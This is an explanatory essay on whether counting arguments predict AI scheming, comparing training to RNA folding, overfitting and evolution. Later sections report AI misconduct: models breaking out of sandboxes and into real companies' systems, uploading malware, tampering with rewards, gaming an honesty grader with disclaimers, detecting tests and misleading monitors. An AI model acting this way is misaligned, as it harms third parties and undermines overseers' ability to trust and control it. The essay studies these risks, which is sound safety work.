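For chains of 126 units, a million random sequences out of about 7 × 10⁷⁵ were enough to find all 68 shapes known in nature. A million random draws from a list of the roughly 10¹² possible shapes would almost certainly have found none of them. How often mutation produces a shape predicts the outcome, and a list that counts each shape once omits that frequency.

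The close match depends partly on describing shapes broadly. For chains of 55 units, finding all the natural shapes took about 10⁴ random sequences at the coarsest level of description and about 10⁷ at the finest. The database may also overrepresent molecules that scientists find especially interesting. One clear exception to the predictions was the shape that includes transfer RNA, which helps cells build proteins. However, a second database, which infers structures by comparing related sequences, gave similar results.

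Dingle and colleagues suggest that once evolution finds a good enough shape, selection still acts, but mostly by refining the sequence rather than changing the shape. They expect much the same shapes to appear if life started again. Isakova and colleagues found that the starting point strongly limits which protein sequences evolution explores. The two claims are compatible because different sequences can have the same broad shape.

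*A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (2026) reports similar biases in models of RNA folding, protein folding and the assembly of protein complexes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) describes evidence that simple forms tend to be more frequent, which could help explain why so many protein complexes are symmetrical. Dingle and colleagues leave open whether the bias affects evolution as clearly in other biological systems as in RNA.

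### The parallel argument about overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* tests Carlsmith's reasoning on overfitting, a case with a known answer. A network overfits when it learns its training examples but fails on new ones. To do well on new examples, it must compute a fairly specific function (a rule that gives an output for every input). An overfitting network can do almost anything outside the training set. More functions therefore overfit than generalise, so the same reasoning would predict that training produces overfitting.

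Belrose and Pope illustrate this with addition. There are 100 million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one of these sums to each pair, so there are 19,999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions, a number with about 430 million digits. Training on 992 problems rules out all but one in 10⁴²⁶⁷ of them, but the number of remaining functions still has about 430 million digits.

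Nearly all the remaining functions give arbitrary answers to the other problems. Only about one in 10 to the power of 185 million gets more than half of them right. If training drew uniformly from the functions that fit, it would almost certainly not produce a network that could add. But in the experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, the network did generalise to new problems. They add that wider networks, which can compute more functions, usually generalise better than narrow ones.

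Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so an inability to represent such functions doesn't explain why networks generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by poisoning networks, adding a reward for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks fitted the original training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new examples right, when guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. The poisoned networks' weights were often close to those that ordinary training found, so ordinary training avoided bad solutions even though they were nearby.

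These results refute the assumption that all functions that fit the data are equally likely. Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Whether the evidence supports such a low figure depends on why training avoids overfitting and whether the same cause would also prevent scheming.

### Counting weights instead of functions

The RNA results suggest an explanation. A network's weights are like an RNA sequence, and the function the network computes is like the shape that sequence folds into. A function that takes less information to specify can be produced by far more weight settings, because more of the weights can vary without changing the function.

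Suppose, as a simplification, that a network's weights are a million bits of computer code. Storing the answers to 992 addition problems takes about 14,000 bits, which leaves 986,000 free. If a general rule for addition takes 2,000 bits, it leaves 998,000 free. So 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ times as many settings of the weights contain the rule as contain the stored answers. Although far more functions overfit than generalize, a random draw from the settings that fit the training data would almost always produce a network that can add.

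In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether training resembles such a draw. They used tasks with two possible answers, such as sorting images into two groups. For each task they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting weights, stopping when a network got every training example right. They then recorded each network's answers to a separate set of test examples and treated networks with identical answers as computing the same function.

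For comparison, they estimated how often each function would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training data. They used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two sets of probabilities agreed closely across several kinds of network, data and training algorithm. The estimated probabilities of functions that fitted the training data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The most probable functions were simple and made few errors on test examples. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise well mainly because of how weights map to functions, and less because of gradient descent.

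The agreement isn't exact. The choice of algorithm and the number of examples processed at each step shift the probabilities, and the approximation may hide some differences. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues found larger gaps in performance between randomly sampled and trained networks, using a different method to sample networks of finite width.

The number of weight settings that produce a function can affect how often training finds it, even though gradient descent doesn't drift among equally good solutions as a population does. Training starts from random weights, and a function produced by many weight settings tends to have many starting points that lead to it. Mingard and colleagues' measure of how often training finds a function reflects the number of these starting points.

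This mechanism is weaker when every run begins from the same pre-trained network, as often happens in post-training. What the network has already learned can then decide between equally rewarded habits, as it did for Baines and colleagues' models, which were trained on different documents. A count of weight settings would also have to include only networks that had learned from those documents.

Carlsmith treats Mingard and colleagues' results as weak evidence that the route training takes doesn't matter, but guesses that it does matter. He mentions an experiment in which copies of the language model BERT, trained on the same data, sometimes generalised very differently. This shows that the same data can lead to more than one outcome, but not that the route decided between them, because repeated random draws from those outcomes would also give different results.

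### Whether good generalisation shows which goal was learned

One reply to the overfitting parallel extends the story about Bob. Suppose his city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and he played golf. This shows something about his taste in leisure but little about where he eats. Similarly, the fact that training avoids overfitting is evidence about scheming only if both depend on the same preference. Critics would have to identify that preference and show that it works against schemers.

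This reply is an argument for giving scheming some weight when people know very little about training. It doesn't specify how much, and the case for substantial weight weakens as people learn more about what training favours.

In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes objects more directly that a schemer would generalise well by the usual measure, because it has the same reason to do well on an ordinary test as in training. The poisoned networks could be detected because they failed on new examples, which a successful schemer wouldn't do.

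Mingard and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish a schemer from an honest model, because they count two networks as the same function whenever the networks give the same answers on the test set, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. Their evidence that training favours simple functions could still bear on scheming, but only if someone showed which kind of model is simpler.

A critic in the same discussion points out that language models that learn to follow instructions from English examples can also follow instructions in other languages. Many functions would have fitted the English examples but failed in French, and the models learned one that works in both. This shows that networks can generalise as people intend to situations that training did not cover, which is good evidence against the broad claim that developers almost never get what they train for. It is weaker evidence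 against scheming, because a scheming model would also have reason to follow instructions in French.

Belrose and Pope also give two reasons to think that training disfavours schemers in particular. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it could succeed. They also argue that modern networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require.

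These arguments are relevant because they describe differences between models with equal scores. But the argument about long chains of reasoning is less persuasive for systems that write out many steps before they answer. Byrnes adds that anyone discussing a very powerful AI has assumed that it can plan and deceive, so the difficulty of learning these skills is no longer a reason to doubt that it would scheme.

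Using that ability still takes extra reasoning, because a schemer has to keep checking whether the time has come to act. A model that aims only to do the task can put all its reasoning into the task. Carlsmith thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs any advantage schemers gain from simpler goals, though he isn't sure that either effect is large. If the extra reasoning slightly lowers a schemer's score, the two kinds of model are no longer rewarded equally, and training can favor the one that doesn't scheme.

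### What a count of goals would have to weigh

Carlsmith acknowledges that the space of goals may be infinite and that he uses "count" loosely to mean some measure of how much of that space each kind of goal occupies. The RNA and neural-network results show how much the choice of measure matters. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a 2026 forum post, compares a list of goals to a map on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Each goal takes up one line on the list, but it could correspond to a huge number of weight settings or to very few.

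If each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its share of the weight settings, one 20-bit goal has the same total share as 1,024 goals of 30 bits each. The number of goals still matters under this rule, but many complicated goals can have a smaller combined share than one simple goal. Byrnes sees counting and simplicity as two ways of making the same argument. An instruction that sets the goal to helpfulness is longer than one that leaves the goal blank for random bits to fill, and most ways of filling the blank give some other goal.

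Carlsmith roughly estimates how large this advantage might be. He imagines a model with a trillion weights that uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. On average, each concept then takes up no more than a millionth of the model. A capable schemer would also need to understand what its developers want, so both kinds of model use weights to represent these concepts. The remaining difference is in how many weights each needs to make one particular concept its goal.

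Picking one concept out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits. Suppose that one of them would make an acceptable goal, each of the others would produce a schemer, and all are equally easy to instil through training. The odds would then be about 10,000 to one in favour of a schemer, and 13 bits of selection toward the acceptable goal would make them even. If an acceptable goal had to combine three particular concepts, selecting it would take about 40 bits. These figures are only illustrative, but they are tiny compared with the trillion bits in Yudkowsky's description of possible minds, because the model has already learned the concepts that make up its goals.

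It may also be wrong to count goals as separate parts of a network. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a second component chooses the one it predicts is least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The second component's goal is to avoid lawsuits, but the system's behaviour also depends on which plans the language model proposes. With enough proposals to choose from, the system might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, because that plan scores best. Two systems with the same internal goal could therefore behave very differently, and counting internal goals would not show the difference.

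Carlsmith is right that a high score in training does not guarantee an aligned goal. But giving every high-scoring goal the same weight is no more justified than giving every RNA shape the same weight, which would have predicted almost none of the shapes found in nature. The weights should reflect how often training produces each goal, and they could favour aligned or misaligned goals. The RNA shapes that mutation produces most often turned out to be good enough for life, but we don't yet have comparable evidence about the goals that training would most often give a very capable AI.

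## Whether training rewards the goals people want

Biologists call a protein functional when it does something that selection can preserve. For example, bacteria with a working beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, outgrow the rest when the drug is present. The target, a working enzyme, is also what selection favors, because a bacterium can't survive by only appearing to break down the drug.

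What training rewards can differ from the aligned goal people want. People define that goal by what they would accept, whereas training depends only on behaviour and its score. The score may reward behaviour that people don't want, for example when a flattering answer gets a higher rating than an honest one. Or the score may be right for all the behaviour it covers, while the system has learned something that produces unwanted behaviour in other situations. More training with the same score makes the first problem worse and doesn't fix the second.

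Biology has this problem too when people want a particular result. Natural evolution avoids it only because nobody was aiming for one. Protein engineers have a saying that you get what you screen for. If the compound they care about is hard to detect, they may test their enzymes on a substitute that changes colour. They can then end up with an enzyme that works very well on the substitute but no better than before on the real compound.

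Evolution has found rare proteins, which shows that selection can reach rare targets when it favors them. To apply this to AI, we also need to know what a trained system does when the training score doesn't match what people want.

### Fodor's frog

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* discusses a similar problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about frogs. Frogs snap at flies, but where nearly every small black dot in the air is a fly, a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies. Selection can't favour either frog over the other, or over one that aims at things that smell like flies. Fodor thought that natural selection therefore couldn't determine what a frog is snapping at, and he attacked the theory on these grounds.

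Belrose and Pope think that people who expect AI training to miss its target make the same mistake as Fodor. They rely on a 2013 reply by another philosopher, Alex Rosenberg, who argued that Fodor had assumed there is an exact inner goal that selection must get right. On Rosenberg's view, the frog has no such goal. It snaps under certain conditions, and "aiming at flies" is a rough human description of what it does. Selection then only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is much easier. Belrose and Pope think the same is true of gradient descent.

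They also give a reason to expect neural networks to be like the frog in this respect. A system with a general planner and a separate slot for its goal would have to store information that is useful only for goals it doesn't have. Training on a particular task favours more specialised mechanisms that use fewer resources. If they are right, a network is less likely to contain a hidden goal that it would pursue by any available means. But specialised mechanisms may be more likely to misfire outside the conditions that shaped them.

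The reply is weakest when circumstances change. If someone fills the frog's pond with floating black pellets, the frog will either eat them or not, even if it has no exact goal, and the outcome matters a great deal to the frog. We can likewise ask what a trained system will do in conditions unlike its training without referring to inner goals. Belrose and Pope accept that this is an open question. They don't claim to know which of a model's learned patterns of behaviour will gain influence in unfamiliar situations, or how those patterns will affect a model that works as an agent over a long period.

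Some evidence supports optimism. John Miller and colleagues found that a network's performance in training predicts its performance on new tests very well, even when the tests look fairly different. However, these results are averages, which could stay high even if a system failed badly in a few rare but important cases. A very capable AI would also help create circumstances it wasn't trained in.

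### Two readings of the human record

Evolution also produced minds that pursue goals, and these minds now live in conditions very different from those that shaped them. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a warning. They argue that selection gave humans proxies for reproductive success, such as the enjoyment of sex, but that these no longer reliably led to it once circumstances changed, for example through the invention of contraception. As evidence, they point to the short queues at sperm banks.

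Jacob Cannell draws the opposite lesson in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He argues that the score is what matters, and that humans have scored extraordinarily well. There are about eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and Cannell puts human success at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants, and nobody has found any. He acknowledges that we couldn't have observed our own species failing in this way. The missing ruins are also weak evidence if very few species ever became intelligent enough to build cities.

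Commenters on the essay objected that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not large populations. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 1% more offspring than their neighbours, but everyone has 10% fewer offspring once the whole population carries it. The gene still spreads, because its carriers have more offspring than non-carriers at every stage, and the population ends up reproducing less. By this standard, someone who chooses to have far fewer children than they could is failing to do what selection favours, however many people there are. Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, and that his argument only requires that humans are not an evolutionary failure.

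Even on Cannell's reading, the comparison is reassuring only if many AIs share power. Human success is measured across billions of people, so humanity can succeed even if many individuals want no children. In a later discussion, Cannell said that a single AI suddenly taking over the world would be more like one medieval person gaining magical powers. He gave a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by evolution's standard, and agreed that this would leave a high risk of disaster.

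Other critics of the comparison deny that evolution had a single target for humans to miss. They argue that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, and that the favoured traits keep changing. Pale peppered moths in England were once better hidden from birds than dark ones. Dark moths gained the advantage after soot blackened the surroundings, and pale moths regained it when the air became cleaner. Biologists can say that selection favoured fitter moths throughout, even though the favoured colour changed.

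On this view, selection gave humans a mixture of drives that we still have, and the wish for children has always competed with the others. Foragers tend to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are less of a burden and useful as workers. People also limited family size long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide. Small modern families may therefore result from the same drives under new conditions. The critics think this should make us more hopeful about AI, because developers can reward the same thing throughout training, whereas what evolution rewarded changed over time.

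But the same drives can still lead to very different actions. People have always feared disease, yet they could eradicate smallpox only in the twentieth century, with vaccines and an international campaign unlike anything that existed when the fear evolved. The critics reply that our distant ancestors would have understood the campaign and celebrated its success, and that we would be happy if an AI extended its drives in the same way. That seems right if the AI's drives are good. Our ancestors would have approved because they shared our fear of disease, and the dispute is about whether training gives an AI drives that we share.

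*The Evolution Argument Sucks* gives another reason not to infer much from humans. Selection acts on genomes, while a brain develops from its genome and learns from its surroundings. For every adult to want something as abstract as genetic fitness, the genome would have to specify that goal reliably in any environment, which may be impossible. AI developers can adjust a network's weights directly. Evolution was more like a developer who could choose the network's design and training settings but not adjust its weights, so its failure to instil a particular goal is weak evidence that AI developers will fail. A commenter suggested a closer parallel between the brain's inborn reward system and the values a person learns during life.

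The essay accepts only the weak lesson that a mind's goals can differ from what selection favoured. It recommends looking at AI directly before concluding anything stronger. Someone who wanted to know how many people had died in a particular war would use reports from that war, if there were any, rather than the average for all past wars.

### From a video game to language models

One of the first clear demonstrations in AI used a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, so heading right earned the same reward as heading for the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent ran to the right-hand end anyway. It could still play the game well, but it had learned to do something other than collect coins. In another test, a simulated mouse that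 had always found cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze kept going there after the cheese had moved.

The researchers largely fixed the problem in CoinRun by moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels. Going right then earned less reward than going for the coin, so training could favour the coin. This is encouraging, because the agent, like the networks that learned addition, found the intended rule among the many that fitted its training. But the researchers already knew they had to separate going right from going for the coin. Developers of a general-purpose AI have to guess which of the many regularities in its training will later fail to hold.

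CoinRun agents were small networks trained only on their game. Large language models have already learned a great deal before they are trained on a new task, and training on a narrow task can change their behaviour far outside it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In some of these answers, it recommended dangerous actions or said that AI should enslave people.

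Betley and colleagues also trained a model on examples where the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training rewarded the same code, but this model didn't start giving misaligned answers to other questions. A likely explanation is that the models learned from what the examples implied about the assistant, which was deceiving its user in one set of examples and helping a teacher in the other.

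Learned cheating can spread in a similar way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained in 80 faulty reinforcement learning environments, where it could get high scores without doing the tasks properly. The resulting model was strongly motivated to score highly. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox (the closed-off system it was supposed to work in) and attacked other companies' computers. It also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

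Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training, and on several of its public models. None behaved as badly, which is good evidence that the faulty environments caused the misconduct. The comparison doesn't show how much harm a few faulty environments do when mixed with many sound ones, as is usual in commercial training.

But such faults are common. When Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month in April 2026 to overhaul them, it flagged more than 10% of those in use. Some allowed cheating, and others were broken or wrongly configured. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" during tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. Critics of the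 evolution analogy point out that developers can keep a reward constant, but this reward was constant and still encouraged the wrong behavior.

Good behaviour can spread too. Training on Kutasov and colleagues' documents and stories reduced blackmail in tests that didn't closely resemble the training. Anthropic also reports that environments designed to teach aligned behaviour can substantially reduce cheating. These results and those of Betley and colleagues suggest that language models generalize from narrow examples. This makes mistakes in training more dangerous, but it also means that developers don't have to anticipate every situation in which they want a model to behave well.

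### Claude's break-ins

Unlike experiments with deliberately bad training, real incidents show what ordinary training has produced. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, and they stated that the model had no internet access, although a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incidents as severe.

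In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly stated in its written reasoning that the whole environment was a simulation.

Anthropic tested that explanation by restarting the model from various points in the incident and changing the evidence it saw. When the evidence showed more clearly that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs one at a time without the rest of the exercise, were much more likely to conclude that the outputs came from a real system. Anthropic calls this biased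 reasoning, because the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Anthropic calls the other main fault recklessness, meaning that the model kept trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm.

Two of the other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real. That was partly luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

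Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. This is evidence against the idea that today's models already pursue strange long-term ambitions whenever they can. The incidents look more like the case of Fodor's frog. In a sealed exercise, a model that captures the data no matter whom it harms may score as well as one that would stop before harming anyone, and the difference appears only when the model can affect real people. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this explanation. It found no single root cause, and biased reasoning didn't become more common during the reinforcement learning runs it examined.

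A model doesn't need an ambition of its own to cause harm, and configuration errors didn't cause every incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI describes another model whose task was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. That model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

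Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning has also become less common across successive Claude models. When Anthropic added more alignment training to reinforcement learning, biased reasoning fell on a test that the training hadn't covered. So training can improve this behaviour, including in at least some new situations, but 30% is still a very high rate for severely harmful actions.

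### When a model suspects a test

Most of this evidence comes from tests, which are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

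Suppose a model misbehaves in one run in ten when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspects a test, its chance of completing 100 runs without misbehaving is about 1 in 38,000, so a clean record would all but rule out such a model. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, it misbehaves in only one run in 250 on average and has a 67% chance of a clean record, so the same 100 runs would be very weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

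Real models may be nothing like this one. A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, or conclude that it is without changing its behaviour. But a clean record alone can't show which of these is happening.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is, because attacking a simulated company harms nobody. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may overstate how often they would harm a real company. But Mythos 5 gave the same justification in the original incident, where the systems were real.

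Reading a model's reasoning helps only if it reliably indicates what the model will do. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Models are also becoming able to solve harder problems without written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A model with this ability might work out that it is being tested without writing anything that shows it.

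Once a model can recognise tests, training may reward it equally for behaving well all the time and for behaving well only during tests, just as evolution may reward a frog equally for snapping at flies and for snapping at black dots. The schemers in Carlsmith's counting argument would behave well during tests as a deliberate strategy, but a model could also learn to do so out of habit, without any plan. To prevent this, developers need to reward and check good behaviour in situations that models can't distinguish from ordinary use.

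That is hard to do even for known problems. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its permitted limits. It has now added such a test, but expects its evaluations to have other gaps.
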